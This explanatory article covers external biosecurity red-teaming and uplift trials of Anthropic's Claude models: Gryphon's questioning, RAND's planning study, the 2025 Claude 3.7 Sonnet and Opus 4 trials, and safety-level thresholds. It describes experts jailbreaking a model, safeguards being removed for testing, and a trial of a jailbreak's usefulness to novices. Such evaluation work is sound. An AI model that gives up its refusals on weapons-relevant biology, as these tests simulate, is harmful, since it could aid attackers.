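# Outside biosecurity testing of Anthropic's Claude models: expert red-teaming and uplift trials since 2023

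## What do biosecurity red-teaming and uplift trials measure?

Claude is a family of large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write and carry out tasks. Since 2023, Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has paid biosecurity specialists to find out whether the models could help someone obtain a biological weapon. The specialists mainly use two methods. In *expert red-teaming*, they question a model at length and judge what dangerous help it can give. In an *uplift trial*, some people attempt a planning task with Claude and others without it, and specialists grade both groups' work. Anthropic uses both kinds of evidence to decide how strongly to guard a new model. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model, partly because of an uplift trial.

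Claude is a general-purpose chatbot, but testers look for a weapons risk in it because the text it learns from includes scientific papers and online discussion of biology. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives two reasons for worrying about biology in particular. A virus can spread far beyond an attacker's first target. Cheaper supplies and standard equipment have also made the material side of the work less of an obstacle, which leaves know-how as more of the barrier. Anthropic placed the danger among low-probability, high-impact scenarios and acknowledged that its own staff disagree about how large it is.

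Two years earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a more specific claim to a Senate subcommittee. He said that AI could help otherwise unskilled people develop biological weapons, and that certain steps involve knowledge that Google and textbooks do not supply, according to Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023). Showing that a chatbot knows biology is not enough to check this claim, because the claim is about what a chatbot provides beyond a search engine.

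### Why one correct answer is not the danger

Many facts relevant to biological weapons are available in any university library, so a model that repeats one gives an attacker little help. Anthropic asked specialists from the consultancy Deloitte, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere where a model could provide real help, and summarised their view in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Obtaining a weapon requires knowledge and skill, attempts often fail, and there are frequently one or more bottlenecks that can stall the whole effort. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come through repeated exchanges over a long period. For that reason, Anthropic did not design its stricter safeguards to block single, commonly available facts, although they often do so anyway.

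Reliability matters in a process like this because a language model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, and one mistake can ruin everything that follows. According to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), the company and its first outside experts began by working out how accurate information would have to be, and how often a model would have to produce it, before it became dangerous. They noted that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information. A model has one advantage over a website, because someone whose attempt has failed can describe the failure and ask it what went wrong. Anthropic argued that this ability to act as an assistant is what separates AI from the internet.

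Written tests miss most of what red-teaming and uplift trials measure. Experts who took SecureBio's multiple-choice virology test averaged 22.1%. Anthropic treated that test as saturated in its *System Card* (2025), the report on tests and safeguards that accompanied Claude Opus 4, because even its previous model had beaten the experts. Anthropic had released that model under ordinary safeguards, so it evidently did not think that outscoring virologists on the test made the model a serious help to an attacker.

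### What questioning a model can show

Red-teaming suits questions that nobody could write in advance. An expert can press for detail when an answer is vague, notice an error in a fluent paragraph, or follow up on help that nobody expected the model to offer. Anthropic estimated in 2023 that a serious attempt takes more than 100 hours, partly because the experts have to learn how to get the best out of a model. They usually produce a written judgment of where the model helps and where it goes wrong.

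Red-teaming does not include a comparison. Casagrande (2023), whose biosecurity firm had red-teamed models for Anthropic, explained this limit to a forum convened by Senator Chuck Schumer in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*. A red-team study can indicate that a model has knowledge an adversary would want, but not whether that knowledge would enable the adversary to do anything, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well.

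The results also depend on who asks the questions. An expert knows what to ask and can discard a wrong answer. The novices Anthropic mostly worries about may be unable to do either, so an expert's session may overstate how much help a novice would get. It may also understate it if the novice has more practice with chatbots than the expert.

### What a control group adds

The missing quantity is *uplift*, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Anthropic (2023) used this idea in the first version of its safety policy, which defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that would not have occurred without it. An uplift trial tries to observe what people can do without the model by setting two groups the same task. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use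 the model. If the groups are otherwise alike, a gap between their scores reflects what the model added. The control group's score also shows how well people do with ordinary tools alone.

Writers do not always distinguish expert red-teaming from uplift trials. The American research institute RAND (2024) used the term "expert red-teaming" for an exercise in which teams of researchers played hostile groups and wrote plans for a biological attack. RAND randomly assigned some teams to use a language model and the internet, and the others to use the internet alone, then asked experts to score the plans. Because it had a control group, the exercise was effectively an uplift trial.

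The study also shows how fragile such results can be. Casagrande, whose firm worked with RAND, reported preliminary findings that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack significantly better than teams without one, but planned the scientific side no better. He warned that few teams had taken part, and that many participants were unfamiliar with language models and may have used them badly. According to Anthropic's later summary, the final result showed no statistically significant difference between plans made with and without a model, meaning that chance could readily explain any difference.

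In Anthropic's own written trials, each participant drafts an *acquisition plan*, a plan for obtaining a biological weapon. Specialists grade the plans with a rubric, a scoring sheet that covers the key steps. The percentage score measures how well a plan meets the rubric, not the probability that the plan would succeed.

A plan can handle most steps well and still contain an error that would stop it from working in reality, so graders also look for these *critical failures*. Anthropic reported that in an early study of this kind, even the highest-scoring plan from a participant with access to a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

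The *uplift ratio* is the average score of the group with the model divided by the control group's average. For example, if the control group averages 20% and the group with the model averages 40%, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 20 percentage points. If the averages were 60% and 80%, the difference would still be 20 points, but the ratio would be about 1.33. Anthropic has reported its trials mainly as ratios and has set numerical danger thresholds for them.

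Ordinary Claude would refuse much of this work, so a trial that used it would partly measure the refusals. When possible, Anthropic instead gives participants and red-teamers a *helpful-only model*, a version without the trained refusals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) commits the company to testing versions without safety mechanisms, on the assumption that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the model. But a model without refusals may still not show its full ability. On one long virology task in 2025, Anthropic found that the final versions of its models outscored the helpful-only ones.

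Even a well-run written trial produces only a document. Anthropic called such trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real scenarios, in which an attacker also needs materials, persistence and *tacit knowledge*, practical laboratory skill that is hard to learn from text. Specialists disagree about how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is. In 2024 Anthropic ran a laboratory pilot in which eight people did basic biology tasks, and saw no sign that Claude helped. The participants who had only the internet also did surprisingly well, which might suggest that the barrier is lower than many suppose. The pilot was too small, and its tasks too basic, to support either conclusion strongly.

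### How much help is too much

Anthropic judges the results against its own Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first issued in September 2023, which ties safeguards to measured capabilities. The RSP groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every Claude model until May 2025, and ASL-3 adds stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic also uses "the ASL-3 threshold" to mean the capability that makes those safeguards necessary.

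In the version that applied to Claude Opus 4, that capability was "to significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to create or obtain, and deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background. According to an appendix, the test compares what hypothetical attackers could achieve with full access to the model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023. It assumes the attackers have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start.

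Anthropic wrote that it wanted to measure risk relative to the world of 2023. The fixed year matters because if each new model were compared only with the tools of its own day, including other chatbots, a large rise in risk could build up through steps that each looked small. Anthropic conceded in the same footnote that the comparison is hard to make in practice. One difficulty is that a control group in 2025 can't be given the internet as it was in 2023.

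The policy's wording is also somewhat loose. The main text covers help to create or obtain weapons *and* deploy them, whereas the appendix says "obtaining, producing, *or* deploying". Under the appendix's wording, significant help with one part would be enough. That is a considerably lower bar, and it fits a trial about acquisition better. Anthropic acknowledged being uncertain how to choose a specific threshold. It keeps a confidential list of the capabilities that would lead it to strengthen its protections.

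The weapons threshold for ASL-4, the next level, concerns far more capable users, so trials with novices provide little evidence about whether a model has reached it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had no such threshold, and the company added one in March 2025, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach it by substantially improving the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes that already have expert teams, for instance through novel designs or much faster development. Anthropic's working definition was that the model could enable a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class state-backed programme.

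Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Its reports from that year use two other thresholds, CB-1 for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones.

A *rule-out* test is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. If the model fails a task that any dangerous model should be able to do, the developer can stop worrying for now. A *rule-in* test is meant to show that the model has crossed the threshold, so it sets a higher bar and requires consistent success. Most of Anthropic's tests in 2025 were rule-out tests. Anthropic noted that rule-in tests are harder to run because they typically involve trials with people.

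A model's test results may be too strong to rule out that it has crossed a capability threshold but too weak to show that it has. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat such a model as though it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 for this reason, without claiming to have shown that the model had crossed it. By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing a "zone of ambiguity" for biological risk in general. Its models now passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that it was high. Longer studies had not settled how high the risk was, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

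### Why outsiders take part

Judging whether a plan would fail, and at which step, requires people who have spent years working on biological weapons and defences against them. AI companies do not usually employ many such people, and Anthropic described working with experts who had decades of experience as its most important starting point. In 2025 Anthropic still relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

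The other reason is that a developer has a stake in the answer. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on a threshold. Finding that a model is well below the threshold spares the company the expense of stricter safeguards and perhaps a delay. The company can also have an incentive to find dangerous capabilities, since Anthropic had hoped to use evidence of them to persuade governments and rival companies to act. In 2023, Anthropic argued for new, impartial third parties to conduct national security evaluations. Specialists under contract to the developer supply the knowledge it lacks, but coming from outside the company does not by itself make them impartial in that sense.

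## What did outside experts do for Anthropic in 2023, and what did they find?

Anthropic's first outside biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning its model about biological weapons. Anthropic described the project in a blog post on 26 July 2023 without naming the experts. Most public knowledge of their method comes from Rocco Casagrande, then executive chair of the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, which Deloitte later bought. In a written statement to Senator Schumer's forum that December, Casagrande said that Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February and that Anthropic had approached the firm to red-team its models. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that Gryphon was the firm Anthropic hired for the 150 hours of testing.

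The accounts don't match exactly. Some of Casagrande's findings may not be about Claude specifically, because Gryphon also worked for other developers and he mostly described what "LLMs" (large language models) could do. Neither he nor Anthropic said which version of Claude the experts tested.

### How Gryphon questioned the model

Gryphon assigned the work to staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. They wrote a rubric of several dozen questions to ask the model. The questions covered the whole technical path to a weapon, from choosing an agent to planning an attack, and focused on critical gaps in knowledge.

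The experts used a private, secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public product. The model probably still refused some requests, since Anthropic reported that the experts learned to "jailbreak" it, or get answers it was trained to withhold. If so, the tests were less revealing than tests of a helpful-only model, which isn't trained to refuse harmful requests, and may have missed some of the model's knowledge.

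Gryphon asked every question at least ten times because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary. If a model answers a question correctly one time in five, a single attempt will usually fail, but ten attempts will include at least one correct answer about 89% of the time. Even if all ten answers are wrong, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as a quarter.

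Gryphon and the developers also ran a much larger test to find out whether the models were improving. They put more than a dozen questions 10,000 times to versions that simulated the performance of models from several months or a year earlier. With 10,000 answers to one question, chance would typically shift the measured success rate by no more than about one percentage point, so even a small improvement would be visible. Casagrande did not explain how the developers simulated the older models or how the answers were marked. If Gryphon asked each question 10,000 times, there were more than 120,000 answers, and software must have done most of the marking. Anthropic wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could run repeatedly, and it reported developing quantitative evaluations during the project.

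### What the experts found

The models made frequent mistakes and sometimes invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and some critical questions nearly every time. Casagrande concluded that they could offer useful, accurate and detailed information at every step of the path.

The help a user could get depended on what the user already knew. According to Casagrande, an experienced scientist could get help mainly with subjects in which scientists have no formal training, while someone with less training could get help with basic choices and with experiments that had gone wrong. One member of the Gryphon team, who had done postdoctoral research in a laboratory that studied a dangerous virus, found that the models could solve common problems with that virus at a postdoctoral level. This was one specialist's judgment on one subject, but it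 is probably the most striking finding in his statement, because help with practical problems is the hardest kind to get from a library.

Anthropic was more reserved in its own summary, reporting that frontier models, the most capable at the time, could sometimes produce accurate, useful and detailed knowledge at an expert level. This happened often in some of the areas studied, but not in most. The two summaries are compatible, because "at least sometimes" can describe a success rate of 10% or 90%. Anthropic and Gryphon kept the rates for each question private, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the model was.

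The difference is large when a task has several steps. If a plan needs ten correct answers and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right about 35% of the time. If it gets each one right half the time, the figure falls to about 0.1%. Real users can check answers and try again, so these figures exaggerate the difficulty for people who can recognise errors, though they may be fairly realistic for novices who can't.

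The clearest sign that models were improving came from the test on simulated earlier models, which were significantly less able to answer the questions. Casagrande inferred that the next generation would make fewer of the current mistakes. He wrote that a year earlier his team would probably have judged the risk to be low because the models did not understand scientific concepts, and that a year later models that could truly aid misuse might already exist. Anthropic also found signs that larger models were more capable in this area, and it expected that access to outside tools could improve their performance in biology too.

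### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic reported that the project had already led it to introduce safeguards. One was a change in training meant to help the model distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It used *constitutional AI*, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow an explicit set of principles. The company also added classifier-based filters, separate programs that screen for dangerous content, to make it harder to collect the series of connected, expert-level answers that an attacker would need. Amodei (2023) told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* that the company had also built systems to identify and disrupt users who tried to break its rules.

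The experts tested a model with some of its protection removed, so their findings don't describe the Claude that the public could use after the changes. Anthropic wrote that the training change "meaningfully" reduced harmful outputs but gave no figures, so readers can't tell how large the reduction was.

Anthropic then hired Gryphon again to work out which kinds of misuse its models should be trained not to help with. The firm held workshops with more than 20 biosecurity experts. It asked them which scenarios were most dangerous and which gaps in knowledge currently prevent those scenarios, so that it could identify the gaps a future model might close. Besides weapons that kill people, the resulting list included damage to ecosystems, attacks on the part of the economy that depends on biology, interference with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, and the reconstruction of information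 removed from sensitive scientific documents.

In the workshops, experts gave their opinions about what to prevent, but did not test whether Claude could help with any of it. The workshops did address a weakness of the first exercise, whose rubric was built around one route to a weapon and so could not detect help with kinds of harm that nobody had thought to ask about.

### The two-to-three-year forecast

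Anthropic concluded from the project that a model without safeguards could speed up a person's efforts to misuse biology, compared with using the internet alone, and could let people do things they otherwise could not. The company judged both effects to be "likely small today, but growing relatively fast". It worried that the risk could become real in two to three years, rather than five or more.

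Amodei gave the senators the same forecast a day before the blog post appeared. He said current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, he said, suggested a substantial risk that models could supply all the missing pieces unless developers added suitable safeguards. Bloomberg News' *Anthropic's Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) reported that he singled out this medium-term danger for its "alarming combination of imminence and severity".

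The forecast was based mostly on the general pace of AI. Amodei estimated that the number of chips used to train a leading model was growing two- to fivefold each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that the efficiency of training methods roughly doubled every year. Multiplying his figures gives growth of about six to 20 times a year, but a tenfold increase in these inputs does not mean a tenfold increase in useful help with biology. The biological evidence was that larger models did better and simulated older ones did worse. That is good evidence that ability was rising but only weak evidence about when it would reach a particular level, especially as nobody had measured what level would be enough.

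Some biosecurity scholars doubted that anyone could make such a projection. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, told Semafor that people tend to imagine new technologies will develop straightforwardly and to ignore the difficulties their users face. Her research suggested that each stage of a weapons project needs different, highly trained specialists. She argued that a model might replace some of their work but not their tacit knowledge. If she is right, a novice could use a model that answers every question in Gryphon's rubric correctly and still be far from able to build a weapon.

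Casagrande had come to the opposite view about how worried to be. He told Semafor that the models were far more capable in science than he had expected, and he also took the concern to the White House. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) described him arriving with a box of test tubes that held the unassembled ingredients of a potential pandemic, prepared from a chatbot's instructions. Dance reported in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had packed such a box in 2023 with ChatGPT's help, and that a colleague carried it to a White House meeting.

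The two articles very likely describe the same event. If so, the chatbot was OpenAI's, and the box is not evidence about Claude. The box is also poor evidence about novices, because Esvelt is a leading specialist who could recognise a wrong answer.

Kaplan (2023), Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum* that the company did not believe existing systems posed "an imminent concern". He was writing about AI systems in general, for the same forum at which Casagrande gave evidence. His position is consistent with the July forecast, though it sounds much calmer than the testimony about grave threats to national security.

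The forecast's window, July 2025 to July 2026, has closed, but the forecast is hard to check because it concerned models without safeguards, and Anthropic kept safeguards on the models it released. The company introduced its stricter ASL-3 protections in May 2025, slightly before the window opened, but as a precaution. By the end of that year, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by RAND, argued that the danger had become real. In particular, the paper challenged the importance of tacit knowledge and warned that safety assessments that rely on it could create a false sense of security.

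Anthropic has since published some evidence from actual use, reporting in September 2026 that it had banned accounts in five cases where researchers had used Claude for work that might support biological weapons. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*, the company found no concrete instance of anyone pursuing a harmful purpose and acknowledged that the research might have been beneficial. It suspected that the users had links to governments or militaries in countries where it bars access, had hidden who and where they were, or both. Because these users were already scientists, the cases provide little evidence about Amodei's main warning, which was that AI would widen the range of people able to carry out an attack.

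### The comparison that nobody had made

Anthropic's first conclusion in 2023 compared a model with the internet, but its experts had worked without a control group. Anthropic recognised this gap and said it was very important to repeatedly run an experiment measuring how much models speed up harmful work compared with, for example, a search engine.

Five months later, Casagrande called it a major shortcoming that nobody had yet done a large enough comparison to establish how much language models could help someone misuse biology, or in what way. He wanted such experiments to test whether the models lower the barrier to misuse at all, and to identify which kinds of information help most so that developers would know what to restrict.

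The RAND planning study came closest to such a comparison. Its preliminary results had led Casagrande to report a significant advantage on the operational side of an attack. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reported the final result the following January, and it does not support his claim.

The main experiment involved 12 teams of three people and four invented scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a language model called A, and one also had a model called B. RAND kept the models' names secret, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude was one of them. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours per person to write a plan. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

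Four specialists in biology and four in security then scored the plans from 1 (completely unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and scored them again. RAND combined the biology and operations scores into a measure of *viability*, which is the square root of their product. This formula gives a lopsided plan a lower viability than a balanced plan with the same average score. A plan that scores 3 on both counts has a viability of 3, whereas one that scores 5 and 1 has a viability of about 2.2.

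| Average score (1 to 9) | Internet only | Internet and a model | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | 0.37 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | 0.41 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and all of these are well above that. The teams with a model did score slightly higher on operations, so Casagrande was right about the direction. Most of that advantage came from the teams using model A, which scored 0.88 points above the internet-only teams, but that gap had a p-value of 0.14.

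It is unclear why his account differed. He may have seen scores from before the specialists' meeting, or he may have used "significantly" in its everyday sense. RAND ran three extra teams with unusual mixes of experience, all with access to a model, but including them does not strengthen the finding. On the published figures, it reduces the operational advantage from 0.31 to about 0.23 points.

The extra teams also show how much depends on who is in a team. Two of them had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team was highly experienced with language models, and its plan scored highest. The chat logs and interviews suggested that it did well mainly by reading the scientific literature carefully, rather than through skilled use of AI. Its score was probably also too high, because only four specialists marked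 its plan, without the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

Mouton and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the language models of summer 2023. With 12 teams, the study could have detected a difference of about one point on the nine-point scale, and they estimated that confirming a difference as small as 0.22 would have required ten times as many teams. The study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. However, no team produced a plan that the specialists considered satisfactory, with or without a model, so neither model had made the task easy.

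Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had stated its conclusion too broadly. RAND had announced that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, but it had studied only the ability to write a plan. The report itself is worded more carefully and acknowledges that the results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

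The study was also not fully independent of Gryphon. The firm helped design the exercise and supplied 18 of the 45 people who wrote plans, and two of the eight specialists who scored the plans had ties to it. If anything, this makes the result a more credible check on Casagrande's alarm, because his own colleagues took part in a study that found no measurable benefit.

The two projects also tested different things. RAND's teams used models with their ordinary refusals in place. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, and most of the teams that had it relied on the internet instead, particularly for biology. Model B gave more information, but its users had to spend time checking its answers, and one team thought it might have slowed them down. RAND's result is therefore reasonable grounds for doubting that 2023 models with refusals gave planners a large advantage, but it is much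 weaker evidence about a model without refusals, the kind Anthropic's forecast was about.

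## How were the uplift trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 run, and what did they find?

By early 2025, Anthropic was running the kind of comparison that Casagrande had found missing. In February it reported two uplift trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in May it reported a third, covering Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time. Participants spent up to two days writing an acquisition plan, with or without Claude. On average, those with Claude scored between 1.7 and 2.5 times as high as those without. But nobody in any group wrote a convincing plan free of critical failures.

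### Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025

According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, some of the participants were Anthropic employees and the others came from an outside firm, Sepal AI. Anthropic reported the two groups' results separately. It called the participants in one of the studies novices but did not describe their education. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) covers a later version of the same trial, in which the participants had backgrounds in science, technology, engineering or mathematics but no experience in biology. If the participants in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet trial were similar, they were a reasonable match for the attackers in Anthropic's policy, who have only basic technical training. The employees may have been a poorer match, because people who work at an AI company probably use language models more skilfully than most.

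Each participant had 12 hours over two days to draft a comprehensive plan. RAND's three-person teams had up to 20 times as much working time. Anthropic expected that a real attacker without expertise would need a model's guidance for weeks or months. A two-day trial can't reproduce that, and in particular, nobody could try a step, fail, and ask Claude what had gone wrong. But Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might get most of the benefit quickly, by using a model to write a good plan and then carrying it out alone. The trials come closer to testing that possibility.

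All participants could use any software they liked, and nobody coached them in using it. The control group had only "basic internet resources", while the other group also had Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its safeguards removed. Anthropic did not explain what counted as basic. If the control group could consult other companies' chatbots, or read the AI-written answers that some search engines place above their results, it had some AI help too, and the trials would understate how much a language model adds to an ordinary search. If Anthropic barred such tools, the control group's internet was closer to that of 2023, the baseline in the company's policy.

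Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. Anthropic later explained that scores in its uplift studies reflect how close a participant's work came biologically to a working solution. Anthropic interpreted an average below 50% as suggesting that several key steps were wrong.

Participants from Sepal AI averaged 24% ± 9% without Claude and 50% ± 21% with it, a difference of 26 percentage points. Anthropic's employees averaged 27% ± 9% without Claude and 57% ± 20% with it, a difference of 30 points. The uplift ratio was about 2.1 in both groups. Two quite different groups benefited to nearly the same degree, so the employees' familiarity with Claude can't be the main explanation for the uplift. The similar results are less useful as a check on the grading, because Deloitte graded both groups' plans.

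Anthropic did not explain the ± figures, which could describe either the spread of individual scores or the uncertainty in each average. If they describe the spread, participants' scores varied about twice as much with Claude as without it, perhaps because some people were much better at getting help from the model or at noticing when it was wrong.

One Anthropic employee, almost certainly in the group with Claude, scored 91%. If that group had eight to ten members, as Anthropic's groups did in May, its other members averaged only about 52% or 53%, and without that 91% the ratio would fall from about 2.1 to just under 2. But the best score may matter more than the average when the worry is that one capable person could cause a catastrophe.

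Even that plan would have failed, since no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures.

The participants also didn't use the version of the model that Anthropic released. The company tested six versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from different stages of its development, and it used several in the trials without specifying which group had which. It did not repeat the trials with the final version, but it checked that this version's scores on all the automated tests fell within the range of scores from the version used in the trials. The check makes a large increase in the model's knowledge unlikely, but it is only indirect evidence of how much the final version would help a novice.

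The February trials found that Claude could help people write better plans. Anthropic had run an earlier version of the trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), and reported that the two models performed comparably.

### The ten-day delay

The results delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to a 2026 TIME investigation of Anthropic that the Ukrainian news site Hvylya summarised. In February 2025, five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which studies Claude's most advanced abilities, were at a conference in Santa Clara, California, when they learned that a controlled trial had indicated that the forthcoming model could help terrorists make biological weapons.

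The team, led by Logan Graham, hurried back to their hotel and spent hours studying the results. They still weren't sure whether the model was safe, and Anthropic held back the release for ten days.

Much of this account probably rests on what Anthropic's staff remembered a year later. Booth wrote in *Behind my first TIME cover* that he reported his cover story on the company through nearly a dozen interviews with executives and researchers and three days inside its headquarters. He credited two fact-checkers and thanked an Anthropic employee for arranging deep access. The fact-checking is a reason to trust the outline of the story. But a delay for safety reflects well on a company that wants to be known for caution, and Anthropic has not published any document from those ten days.

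Anthropic gave a much calmer account when it released the model, and its description of the release decision did not mention a delay. It concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds for ordinary ASL-2 safeguards to remain appropriate.

Part of that description fits the TIME story. The frontier red team normally writes a report on a model's capabilities, and a separate internal team, Alignment Stress Testing, criticises it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two teams went through several extra rounds of criticism and revision because the initial results had "revealed complex patterns" in the model's capabilities. Anthropic also consulted outside experts about the final results. This work could easily take ten days.

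The trials did not change Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety level, but Anthropic wrote that there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards. The company also sped up its work on classifiers because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved in every area and had given participants some uplift.

It is unclear which result caused the alarm. The 91% plan is an obvious candidate, but Anthropic has not connected it with the delay. An average score twice that of the control group might have worried the team until it looked closely at the critical failures and the results for the earlier Claude model. The extra reviews may have resolved the team's doubts, or Anthropic may have published a firmer conclusion than some of its staff would have written. People who knew the trial well reportedly studied its results for hours and could not tell whether the model was safe to release.

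### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025

For its next models, Anthropic recruited all the participants from outside, through two companies, Sepal AI and Mercor. It divided them into groups of eight to ten and gave them up to two days to write an acquisition plan. One group used Claude Opus 4, one used Claude Sonnet 4, and a control group had only basic internet resources. If there was a single control group, 24 to 30 people took part.

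Anthropic again removed Claude's safeguards, let everyone use any software and gave no hints about how to use it. The participants with Claude used it on Claude.ai, the company's ordinary website. They could turn on extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, and use Claude's Research tools. Apart from the missing safeguards, this was probably close to how a novice would use Claude in practice.

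Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4.

| Model and date | Participants | Without Claude | With Claude | Difference in points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Sepal AI | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 | about 2.1 |
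| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Anthropic employees | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 | about 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Sepal AI and Mercor | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 | 2.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Sepal AI and Mercor | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 | 1.70 |

Deloitte changed its rubric between February and May, so the table can give a misleading impression of progress between the two rounds. In the table, Claude Sonnet 4 seems to have helped people less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, but the updated rubric lowered the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 1.53. Because of the rubric change, the similar control scores in the two rounds are also not strong evidence that the control groups were equally able.

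Comparing Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 is more reliable, since Anthropic tested them in the same round. The group with Opus 4 scored 21 points higher, or 1.5 times as high, and that gap does not depend on the control group's score. But it probably exaggerates the difference between the released models, because the trial used an early version of Sonnet 4 that was likely less capable than the final one. A novice using the released Sonnet 4 without its safeguards might have gained more than the ratio of 1.70 suggests.

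Anthropic described the Sonnet 4 findings as initial and planned more analysis and testing, but didn't expect this to change its decision to release that model under ASL-2. The decision also rested on other evidence, including the judgment of Deloitte's specialists, who had questioned both models. Opus 4's result was close enough to Anthropic's danger threshold that the company could not rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards.

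If the ± figures describe the spread of scores, then in February scores varied much more among people with Claude than among people without it. In May, scores in the Opus 4 group varied no more than in the control group, although its average was far higher. That would suggest that Opus 4 helped most of its users, whereas Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped some a great deal and others only a little. This reading is tentative because the groups were small and the two trials used different rubrics and participants.

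Every participant's plan in the May trial had critical failures, including those written with Opus 4. If Anthropic had counted only workable plans, all the groups would have scored zero and the trial would have found no uplift. How much the extra rubric points matter depends on whether an attacker could find and correct the remaining errors. Participants wrote plans but couldn't test them, so the trial can't show how often a novice would discover an error.

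These results look very different from RAND's, probably in part because the models were better. Anthropic had also removed the refusals that held back some of RAND's teams, and it tested novices, who had more to learn from a chatbot than a team that included a biologist.

The scoring also differed, with RAND's specialists judging whole attack plans and Deloitte checking the separate steps of acquiring a weapon. A plan that goes from several fatal errors to one may gain many points on a rubric like Deloitte's and still be unworkable, so Anthropic's trials may have been better at detecting partial progress.

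An appendix to Anthropic's safeguards report describes another uplift trial, which tested whether a jailbreak gave novices useful help. Anthropic split 24 people into three groups of eight and gave them up to 16 hours to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group used internet search alone, one used a model without safeguards, and one used a safeguarded model with the jailbreak. The group whose model had no safeguards scored significantly higher than the other two. The jailbreak group's scores did not differ significantly from the search-only group's, even though Anthropic had given the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems.

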